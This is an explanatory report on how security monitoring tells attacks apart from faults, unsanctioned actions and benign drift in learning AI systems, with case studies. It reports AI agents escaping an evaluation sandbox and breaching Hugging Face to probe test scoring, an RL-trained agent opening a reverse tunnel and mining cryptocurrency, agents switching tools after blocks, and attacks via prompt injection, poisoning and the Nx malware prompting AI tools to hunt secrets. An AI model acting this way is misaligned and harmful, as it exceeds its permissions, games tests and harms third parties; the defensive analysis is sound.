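# Telling attacks from unexplained behaviour and benign change in AI systems that learn

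## How does security monitoring decide that activity is malicious?

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of misuse. Computers record much of what happens on them, such as who logged in, which program opened which file, and where a connection went. Security staff call these records telemetry, and even a small company produces more of it than people could read. Software therefore checks it first and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, and a human analyst reviews the alarm. Automated intrusion detection dates from about 1980. For most of the time since, it has monitored people using programs, and programs that behaved the same way from day to day.

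Security monitoring now has to cover AI systems. Many are learning systems, whose behaviour changes after deployment through retraining, stored memory, feedback, or new tools and instructions. Some are AI agents, models that act through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. When such a system does something unexpected, the cause may be an attacker, a bug, or simply something the system learned. The standard detection methods were developed when there was little need to tell these causes apart.

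### Signatures, baselines and written rules

Signature detection flags activity that matches a known attack pattern. A simple signature is the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, which triggers an alarm if a matching file appears on any company laptop. The method relies on somebody having already seen the attack, on the attack leaving the same trace next time, and on nothing legitimate leaving that trace. Under these conditions, signatures are fast, and the analyst knows at once what the alarm means. They are less reliable against an attacker who varies the attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out that a looser signature can catch more variants but causes more false alarms. He also reviewed a large test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which signature detectors did much worse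 on attacks that were new to them.

Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a baseline, which is a record of normal activity. If an accounts clerk who opens about thirty files on a working day opens four thousand on a Sunday night, the monitor raises an alarm, even though the activity matches no known attack. Dorothy Denning gave the idea its general form in her 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which proposed keeping a statistical profile of how each subject (a user, or a program acting for one) normally uses each object, such as a file or a device. One of her tests takes the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values can fall that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. With d = 4 that is about 6%, and usually far less in practice. This guarantee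 holds only while new values come from the same distribution as the old ones.

A baseline can expose an attack nobody has seen before. This works only if normal behaviour is steady enough to record and attacks look different from it, and either condition can fail. Axelsson already listed as a known weakness that an attacker might teach the system to treat his activity as ordinary. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, describes a subtler case: automated agents that run steadily for long periods can become statistically normal to a learned model, although no human user could keep such regular hours. More often, the system flags harmless activity, which is why human analysts must check whether an anomaly is merely unusual or an actual threat, as Rhode (2023) explains in *AI for Security*.

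Specification-based detection flags activity that breaks a written rule about what is allowed. For example, a print server may be allowed to read its queue and write to the printer, but not to start a command shell. Starting one raises an alarm even if no attacker has ever tried that route. A job that runs once a year raises no alarm if the rules permit it, even if it looks unusual against the baseline. This method assumes that someone can write down in advance what the system is for, which is easy for a print server but much harder for an AI agent, whose task is given as a paragraph of English. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the problems of running agents, observes that because agents reach their tools through natural-language reasoning, their security boundaries are often implicit and difficult to enforce. Agents doing ordinary work also set off rules that security teams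 wrote for human users.

### Hostile, unauthorised and harmful are different things

People tend to read a security alarm as "someone is attacking us". That runs together whether anyone meant ill, whether the actor had permission, and whether any damage followed. The answers come apart all the time, with no AI involved:

| Event | Hostile? | Authorised? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester breaks into a server under contract to its owner | No | Yes | No |
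| A salesman copies the client list he has access to, and sells it | Yes | The access, yes; the sale, no | Yes |
| An engineer deletes the live database, thinking it is a copy | No | Usually | Yes |
| A nurse looks up a neighbour's file out of curiosity | No | No | Perhaps |
| An outsider guesses passwords all night and gets nowhere | Yes | No | No |

A written rule tests only whether activity is authorised. A signature match is evidence of hostility because the activity resembles earlier attacks, which is also why a contracted security tester triggers it. A departure from the baseline shows only that something is unusual, and the analyst has to find out whether it was authorised, hostile or damaging. Evidence of damage tends to appear later and in other records, such as a customer's complaint.

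Work on AI agents has inherited this confusion, though some of it is careful. *Agent System Operations* defines a security anomaly as an operation that violates a security policy, an access-control rule or an identity constraint. This definition covers unauthorised activity, and the survey adds that the anomaly need not come from the agent's own intention or from a malfunction. When agents delegate work to one another, a compromised agent can lead others into actions they have no authority for, even when nothing is wrong with those agents themselves. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents an anomaly detector for agents, includes as a source of anomalies a tool that returns implausible output with no harmful intent behind it.

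Practitioners face the same confusion when they have to report something. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?", and another found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

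### Why most alarms are false

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and it most directly affects the analysts who investigate them. A vendor can measure the first two rates in a laboratory, but precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, which is low.

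Take a company whose systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 1%. That gives 99 true alarms. It also gives an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900 events, which is 9,999 false ones. Of 10,098 alarms in the day, then, just under 1% are real. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation in general form:

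precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Axelsson illustrated the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. He then applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-positive rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share drops to 58%. All the anomaly detectors he had results for produced false alarms at at least ten times that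 rate. The best signature detectors came close to the required rate, though he doubted how far those results would apply to real networks.

Precision depends far more on how the detector treats legitimate activity than on how many attacks it catches. If the company's detector improves from catching 99% of attacks to catching all of them, precision rises from 0.98% to 0.99%. If the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, precision rises to 9%. This matters for systems that learn because bringing them in changes a company's legitimate activity.

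Suppose the monitored systems start behaving in new ways while the attackers and the detector stay the same, and the false-positive rate rises to 3%. There are now 29,997 false alarms a day and still 99 true ones, so precision falls to about 0.33%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 313 full-time analysts, up from about 105. No company hires that many, and Axelsson expected that the person in charge would instead learn to ignore the alarms. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, but studies of control rooms in power stations and mills suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

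So a detector's false-positive rate depends on the environment where it was measured, and a rate based on one year's traffic may not hold the next. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA test had hidden this. The testers varied the attacks between the training data and the final test, but he conjectured that they had left the background traffic unchanged and so had not tested how the detectors handled new but harmless behaviour. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

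The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because it treats every event as a separate trial when a real intruder usually causes many. Axelsson granted that someone using a stolen account would probably touch far more than ten records, which gives a monitor that links events more evidence. He also called his probabilities subjective. Still, several detectors in his review had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and a modest adjustment to the base rate would not close the larger gaps.

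### How a deployed AI system changes

After training, a model's parameters may stay frozen for good, as Rhode explains, or its owner may update them from time to time or continuously. That is only part of the story for an agent. *TraceAegis* describes an agent as a policy, π, that maps a history to the next action. The history at step t is everything the agent has done and everything that came back: (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where each a is an action, such as a call to a tool, and each o is the resulting observation. An agent can therefore begin to act differently because π has changed or because something it reads has. In practice there are six main routes:

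- The developer retrains the model or replaces it with a new version.
- Users' ratings and corrections go into further training. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues wanted to know how teams bring in the latest customer feedback for fine-tuning, which means extra training on a narrower set of examples.
- The agent saves notes to memory during one task and reads them back in a later one.
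- The operator edits the standing instructions that the model reads before each task.
- Someone connects a new tool. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced, lets any compliant model use any compliant tool, so this can be quick.
- The environment changes. The agent is the same, but the websites, documents, customers or other agents it deals with are different.

Retraining changes the model's parameters (π), and so does feedback when it is used for training. The other ways an agent's behaviour can change may leave the parameters untouched. When the parameters are unchanged, a security team that compares the model file with last month's copy will find no difference, even though the agent may be doing something it has never done before.

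Even an unchanged agent may produce different results when given the same task twice, as Rao and colleagues note, so a single odd run is weak evidence that anything has changed. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and the workshop report lists detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring. Part of the difficulty is that a monitor has to keep a baseline from one session to the next to notice that an agent has shifted over weeks. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current frameworks for deploying agents don't provide for that.

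### What can lie behind a surprising action

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices starts sending customer records to an outside address it has never used. The telemetry shows the account, time, address and number of bytes sent.

The activity could be an attack, a change or action that a hostile party causes on purpose, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a supplier's PDF. It could be a fault, caused by an error in code, configuration or infrastructure rather than by a hostile party, such as an update that put a test address where the live one belonged. It could be unsanctioned behaviour, an action the agent took without its operator's permission and without an outsider inducing it. For example, the agent may have found a free file-conversion service on the web and used it to finish the job. Or it could be benign drift, a gradual change in data or behaviour that no hostile party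 caused. For example, the firm may have been moving its customers to a new payment processor, and the first of the agent's invoices went there this week.

All four cases produce the same log line. Only the hidden instruction is hostile and only the new processor is authorised, but customers could come to harm in any of the four if the records end up somewhere that handles them carelessly. Each case also needs a different response. An attack requires a search of everything else that supplier sent, and a fault requires a rollback. The conversion service calls for a tighter limit on what the agent may do, while the new processor needs to be added to the baseline, the record of what is normal. A team that mistakes an attack for drift will add the attacker's address to that baseline, and a team that mistakes drift for an attack will stop the company's payments.

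*Agent System Operations* links many security anomalies to excessive agency, meaning that an operator has given an agent more autonomy or privileges than it needs. With the extra permissions, a mistaken output can trigger the same unsafe operation as a manipulated one, so an investigator can't tell from the permissions alone which kind of output caused it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's standard taxonomy of attacks on AI. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models, and adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents for generative models. The most important attacks to distinguish from ordinary change are those that come in through the same channels as legitimate learning and instructions.

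Data poisoning means planting material in what a system learns from, so that it learns what the attacker wants. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev estimated that poisoning roughly 0.001% of the training data can induce failures. Security detectors that learn are exposed to the same kind of attack, which is older than today's models. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech described how his team had fooled a learned detector of computer worms by sending fake traffic alongside the real attack, which in effect manipulated the detector's training data. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, imagines a commercial antivirus product that guards a government network while its vendor keeps retraining it on data from many other clients. Activity on those clients' networks then affects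 what the product misses on the government's network.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. The PDF in the invoice example is one case. The attack doesn't require any change to the model, and the only trace may be a document that looks like any other.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that behavioural monitoring can't find a dormant backdoor in a model's weights, because nothing anomalous happens until the trigger appears. It also argues that a monitor can't then distinguish the response from intended behaviour unless the trigger is known. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong, because a specification-based monitor will flag the triggered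 action if it breaks a written rule. The monitor won't identify the cause, so the action will look like a fault or unsanctioned behaviour until somebody finds the trigger.

### What the older work took for granted

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but very few organisations ran them on live networks. *Outside the Closed World*, by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, offers several reasons. They argued that machine learning works best at recognising more of what it was trained on, as a spam filter does after training on both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has to learn from normal traffic alone and then recognise activity that was not in its training data. Its errors also do unusual harm. A poor book recommendation barely affects a shop, whereas every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.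 Network traffic varies enormously even within a single organisation, and good data for testing a detector are scarce. Somebody also has to work out whether abnormal activity is an attack before the alarm is of any use, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and to understand the network well enough to explain why it raises the alarms it does.

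Learning systems make most of this harder. Denning's profiles assume that a subject has habits and that a departure from them is suspicious. But an agent that has just been given a new tool may behave differently for a legitimate reason, and an agent that serves a whole department under a single account never had one person's habits. The profile can be updated as the agent changes, but then an attacker can gradually shift what counts as normal.

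Sommer and Paxson's advice still works for an agent with one job. The invoice agent deals with a known set of suppliers and addresses, so a team could learn what its alarms mean. The advice helps much less with a general assistant that both writes code and books travel. The semantic gap is also wider with agents. An analyst who sees a clerk open four thousand files can ask the clerk why. An agent will also give an answer, but if someone has poisoned its memory or instructions, it will base that answer on the same poisoned material.

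Axelsson's arithmetic still holds, but it divides events only into intrusions and non-intrusions. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, though he was thinking of the different kinds of intrusion. For learning systems, the non-intrusion category needs dividing, because it now includes faults and unsanctioned actions as well as harmless change. If an agent uploads customer records to a free website without anyone having attacked it, the resulting alarm counts as a false positive, and a team that tunes its detector for precision will suppress it.

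## Why does ordinary AI agent activity set off security alarms?

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor write and test software on a developer's computer. To do this they open command shells, install packages, start other programs and read configuration files, all under the developer's account. An intruder on the same computer does most of these things too. Some of the rules that security companies wrote to catch intruders now trigger alarms when an agent is working normally.

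### A week of alarms on Windows machines

The most direct evidence is *When AI agents look like attackers*, which the security company Sophos published in July 2026. It covers seven days of telemetry from customers' Windows machines in June. Sophos looked at rule hits on programs that a coding agent had started, directly or through another program. It counted machines rather than alarms, so one busy laptop couldn't skew the figures. It sorted the hits using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

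Some of Sophos's rules block an action. Credential access (getting at stored passwords and keys) made up 56.2% of the hits on these rules, and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) made up 28.8%. Other rules only record an action silently, so that the software can group it with other activity. The largest categories for these rules were evasion, at 38.5%, and command and control (contact with an outside server that could be sending instructions), at 34.0%. Agents trigger rules in these categories because they make network calls, start chains of programs and write command lines that resemble an attacker's.

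One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It detects programs that use Windows' data protection service to decrypt a browser's stored data. In the case Sophos describes, Claude Code was operating a browser through a popular add-on called GStack, which ran a command that decrypted the browser's data. Password-stealing malware does the same thing. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign but still thought the rule was right to fire. These judgments are consistent because the rule tests only whether a program has decrypted the credentials.

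In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site. It used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files and that attackers like because it is already on the machine. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different file location, and ten minutes after that it tried several more variations. Three seconds later it switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that can download files, and a different rule blocked that.

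Analysts used to treat a switch from a blocked tool to another one as a sign that a person was at the keyboard. Simple malware follows a fixed list of steps and repeats a blocked step or gives up, while a person reads the error message and tries another way. The switch therefore suggested that an intruder was on the machine at that moment, which made the alarm urgent. AI agents now routinely switch tools too, because they also read the error and try something else.

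The sign was never fully reliable. In a Linux intrusion described in Huntress' *Codex Red*, a plain script worked through five ways of downloading a file until one succeeded. The sign may soon become even less reliable, because malware that calls on an AI model can also adapt, as an account from the security firm Deepwatch predicted.

Sophos's percentages are shares of alarms. The company doesn't say how many machines were running agents, how many tasks the agents carried out, or how many alarms other software caused. Readers therefore can't work out how often an agent sets off an alarm, or whether it does so more often than the developer would. Sophos judged the activity benign from context, such as a familiar add-on or the official Python address. Context wasn't enough in one case, where Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that run at startup. A rule blocked the attempt,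 and Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for. Sophos also sells these rules, so it has an interest in showing that they work as designed, but it says the shift is "not large yet" and calls the data a first pass.

### What other telemetry adds

Sophos also provides the closest thing to a false-alarm rate. *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that were tagged for AI involvement. Analysts confirmed 34 as real attacks, found that 25 were benign developer tools setting off behavioural rules, and set aside the other 27 because they mentioned AI only incidentally. So about 42% of the 59 cases in which AI mattered were false alarms. The share among raw alarms could be quite different, because these had all been serious enough to become cases.

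Nearly all the real attacks involved malware disguised as AI products. Sophos found no confirmed intrusion in which an agent ran the attack with little human involvement. It could have missed an agent's role in an attack, though, because an attacker's agent can run on the attacker's own computers. The victim's telemetry would then show ordinary hacking tools and no AI program.

Elastic, which sells a rival monitoring product, logged the actions of coding agents on its own staff's machines, mainly through Cursor, and published the results in *13 million tool calls*. In about two months it collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of these events would produce over 2,000 false alarms a day across all the machines.

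Much of the activity is the kind that worries security teams. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, and agents constantly read the settings files where developers keep passwords. Elastic also counted more than 300 servers supplying agents with tools, 86% of them used by only one or two people. An anomaly detector that treats rarely used tools as suspicious would flag most of the tools in the company. Elastic measured the activity that Sophos leaves out, but it doesn't report how many alarms that activity set off, so its figures can't be used to calculate an alarm rate.

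Cases from outside Sophos fit its account but are less clear-cut. On one Mac in July 2026, Elastic saw programs under Claude Code log in to a temporary web address, open a tunnel that made a local application reachable from the internet, and install an item to keep this setup running after a restart. Elastic left open whether this was someone checking a business dashboard remotely or an intruder keeping a way in.

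Huntress, a third security company, dealt with a machine on which an AI agent and intruders were both running commands. In March 2026, a developer complained to Codex about a loud fan. Codex slowed the processor, which fixed the noise, but the cause was a cryptocurrency miner that an intruder had installed. When the developer then installed Huntress's monitoring software, it raised alarms about Codex's commands as well as the intruders'. One harmless command checked whether the developer's own web application was responding, which is also how an intruder would look for services on the machine.

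At least two groups of intruders were active. Huntress separated their commands from those of the agent, Codex, by reading Codex's session and chat logs and matching the timestamps. Few security teams could do this for every alarm, though it would have taken less time if the agent had had its own account and log.

### Exempting known agents

People who write detection rules can exempt known agents, so that a rule no longer fires on programs started, directly or indirectly, by claude.exe, for example. Precision depends mainly on how the detector treats legitimate activity, so exemptions could greatly improve it. Sophos expects to tune some rules this way and leave others unchanged. The Hacker News, a security news site, suggested that an exemption might depend on the program that started the activity, the folder it works in, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. It argued that no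 exemption should cover access to stored credentials.

An exemption of the first kind checks which program started an action, but not who told that program to act. Sophos's casework included a repackaged claude.exe that was a malware loader, and a rule that allowed programs by file name would have let it through. Checking the vendor's digital signature catches this, but it doesn't help when the wrong person is directing a genuine agent. Sophos (2026) found an attacker running about 12 AI agents inside a customer's network to develop ways around security products. With prompt injection, an attacker can direct an agent without having access to the machine.

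In the Huntress case, an exemption for Codex's own commands would have removed noise and left the intruders' commands visible, but exempting the whole machine because a developer was using an agent there would have hidden everything. Exempting all processes descended from Codex could also have hidden the intrusion. Huntress concluded that the activity fitted an attack through a known flaw in one of the web applications on the machine, and coding agents often start the applications they are testing. If Codex had started this one, the intruders' commands would have counted as descendants of Codex, and the rule would have ignored them.

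Elastic (2026) took the opposite approach in February 2026, when it published a rule that rated an alert as critical if an AI tool had directly or indirectly launched the program behind it. Elastic's reason was that an attacker might be influencing the tool. One alert was enough, unless it came from one of four excluded detections. By 25 November, the rule required two different detections under the same AI process and excluded nine detections. The excluded detections can still raise their own alerts, but they don't count towards the critical one. Elastic doesn't explain the changes, but too many false alarms seems the most likely reason. It already warns in its notes that companies may need to exempt approved automation.

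Requiring two different detections is a sensible way to filter out isolated noise, but it helps less when an agent keeps trying other methods after one fails. Codex was trying to install Python when its failed download set off one Sophos rule with certutil and, three seconds later, another with bitsadmin. A similar test on that machine would have rated the installation attempt as critical.

### The Nx compromise

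An exemption might let through an attack like the one on Nx, a software-building tool with about 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). On 26 August 2025, an attacker who had stolen a publishing credential released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed up for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025). Installing one ran a script that collected passwords and access tokens and posted them publicly under the victim's own account on GitHub, a site where developers store code.

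The script also checked whether the victim had an AI tool installed (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q). If so, it started the tool in a mode that skips permission requests and prompted it in plain English to list files that might be of interest. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relays the view that this extends attackers' older practice of abusing trusted programs already on the machine. A rule that exempted known agents would not have flagged the search, because a genuine agent was doing something agents do routinely.

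The permission setting wouldn't have identified the attacker either, because developers turn it on to save time. Sophos saw Claude Code running with this setting in a session it treated as developer activity, and Elastic saw a similar setting in the Mac session it couldn't classify.

A monitor could instead check what started the agent. In the Nx attack, a package's installation script launched the AI assistant, which is unusual. This seems a better clue than anything the agent did afterwards, although developers also start agents from scripts, and Elastic notes that Cursor's command-line version runs in automated jobs. The clue also doesn't help when the agent installs the malicious package. Every program the malware starts then descends from the agent, so an exemption based on the parent program would cover the whole theft, not just the file search. Sophos investigated two poisoned AI-related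 packages in its 2025–26 casework and couldn't establish whether a person or an agent had installed either one.

The AI part of the Nx attack, however, did relatively little damage. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined leaked data from over a thousand of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. About half the victims had an AI tool installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could search stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and listed harmless files. Overall, the AI search led to theft in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files stolen this way held fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

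So exempting agents would have done defenders little harm in August 2025, provided that they kept watching the ordinary malware around the agent. But much of the protection came from refusals and failed searches, and a security team can't rely on either with a more capable model.

### What the model's provider can see

The company that provides the model can see the instructions and the model's replies, but it may know little about the network the agent is acting on. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that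 the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and hid the wider purpose from the model. Most of their tools were standard open-source ones that professional testers use. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that its investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts.

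A contracted security tester could have made many of the attacker's requests with the same tools. A test differs from an attack in that the target's owner has agreed to it, which a provider can't establish by reading the conversation. Persistence is only moderate evidence of an attack, since a proper test of a large company also takes days. Anthropic recorded thousands of requests, at several per second, and used this to show that software was doing the work, but that would be equally true of a legitimate automated test. Anthropic's report omits how many legitimate testers the same detection methods flagged, so the methods may be quite precise, but nobody outside the company can tell from the report.

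Claiming to be a tester doesn't always work. One version of the Nx malware included a prompt saying that the AI tools were carrying out an authorised security test, and Wiz linked that wording to the models' refusals. The espionage group used established personas and many small tasks, while the malware relied on a single message, which may explain the different results. If a provider refused everyone who mentioned security testing, it would turn away honest testers and barely slow attackers, who can leave the words out. Another version of the Nx malware described the job as an ordinary file search instead.

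## When an AI system misbehaves, how do investigators learn whether it was attacked?

Alibaba, Hugging Face, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of investigating why an AI system behaved as it did after an alarm or a complaint. These accounts cover four cases in enough detail to follow from the first sign of trouble to the explanation. In two of the cases, security staff first suspected an outside attacker. None of the companies ended up blaming a hostile outsider, although some had much better evidence than others for ruling one out.

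### Alibaba's ROME agent

Alibaba's researchers trained ROME, an agent for programming work, partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent attempts a task inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the team met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team's graphs of training progress had shown no sign of a problem.

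The team first treated this as a conventional security incident and suspected either a fault (badly configured controls on outbound traffic) or a break-in. A break-in was a sensible guess because intruders often mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, as they did on the developer's computer that Huntress investigated, and servers full of graphics processors are an attractive target.

But the violations kept recurring in several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team therefore compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and with the training records, which list what the agent did in each attempt at a task. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

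Timing alone would have been weak evidence. The sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so at a busy moment almost any alert would coincide with some attempt at a task. The team found stronger evidence in the model's logs, which contained the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. In one instance the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets someone outside send commands back in. It had also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

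The team didn't report the date of the alerts or how long the investigation took. It concluded that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour spontaneously, as a side effect of learning to use tools. That is plausible, but the reported evidence rules out only one other explanation, that the prompts requested the behaviour. The team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories and from developer forums, where an outsider can hide instructions. The team knew this was possible, since it later planted malicious files in repositories to generate safety training data, but it didn't report checking what the agent had read before it opened the tunnel.

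It would also help to know who controlled the outside address at the far end of the tunnel and which account, if any, the mining software was set to pay. If either belonged to a known criminal group, a hidden instruction would become much more likely. If the agent had made up the account number, the team's explanation would look stronger. The paper's description of the incident identifies neither the address nor the account.

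### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, flagged a break-in after connecting several signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its first response.

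The company suspected that an unknown attacker was using AI. It correctly concluded from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. It could not tell which language model was involved, or whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely downloadable model that had none.

Hugging Face's investigators ran into a version of this problem when they gave the logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

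OpenAI, meanwhile, didn't know it was involved. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

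The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

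None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. The agents had found some of the credentials on the public internet, where others could have found them too, and OpenAI writes only that the shared credentials meant there could have been a single incident. A matching server name doesn't prove much either, because intruders often work through other people's machines. But two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the storage account and the server. The connection emerged nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and it emerged because OpenAI asked for a routine precaution.

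Hugging Face's full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gave more detailed confirmation on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them. It could match these actions to its own platform's logs and to answers the agents had submitted in the evaluation.

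#### Responding before the cause was known

Hugging Face couldn't wait for any of this. By the time it published its first disclosure, it had closed the flaws the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It would have needed to do nearly all of this even if it had known from the start that the intruder was an AI system trying to do well in a test, because the intruder had held working credentials to its systems, and anyone else who obtained them could have done just as much harm.

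The cause mattered for other decisions. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could stop the evaluation that the agents came from, which Hugging Face could not do. The intention behind a break-in also affects whether a victim should expect an extortion demand and how the law treats the people responsible. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 program that was also an escaped experiment.

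At OpenAI, identifying the cause early seems to have weakened the response. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert flagged a port sweep, in which a program searches a network for services it can connect to. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

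OpenAI doesn't give their reason, but people expect an agent in a hacking test to scan a network. If the same scan had come from an unknown source, someone would probably have cut it off. On 5 July, after the server failed under the load, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, when incident response leaders still didn't know what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

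#### What is still in dispute

One disagreement is about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first account, as reported in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, was much the same. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and around 700 had joined the attack.

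The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they had little to gain from stealing them. They believed, wrongly, that the scoring software would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. This explanation seems better supported than Hugging Face's, because it draws on what the agents wrote while they were acting. Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the five datasets the intruder took, whose names and files suggested a link to such tests. Those datasets would have interested an agent looking for either the answers or the scoring method.

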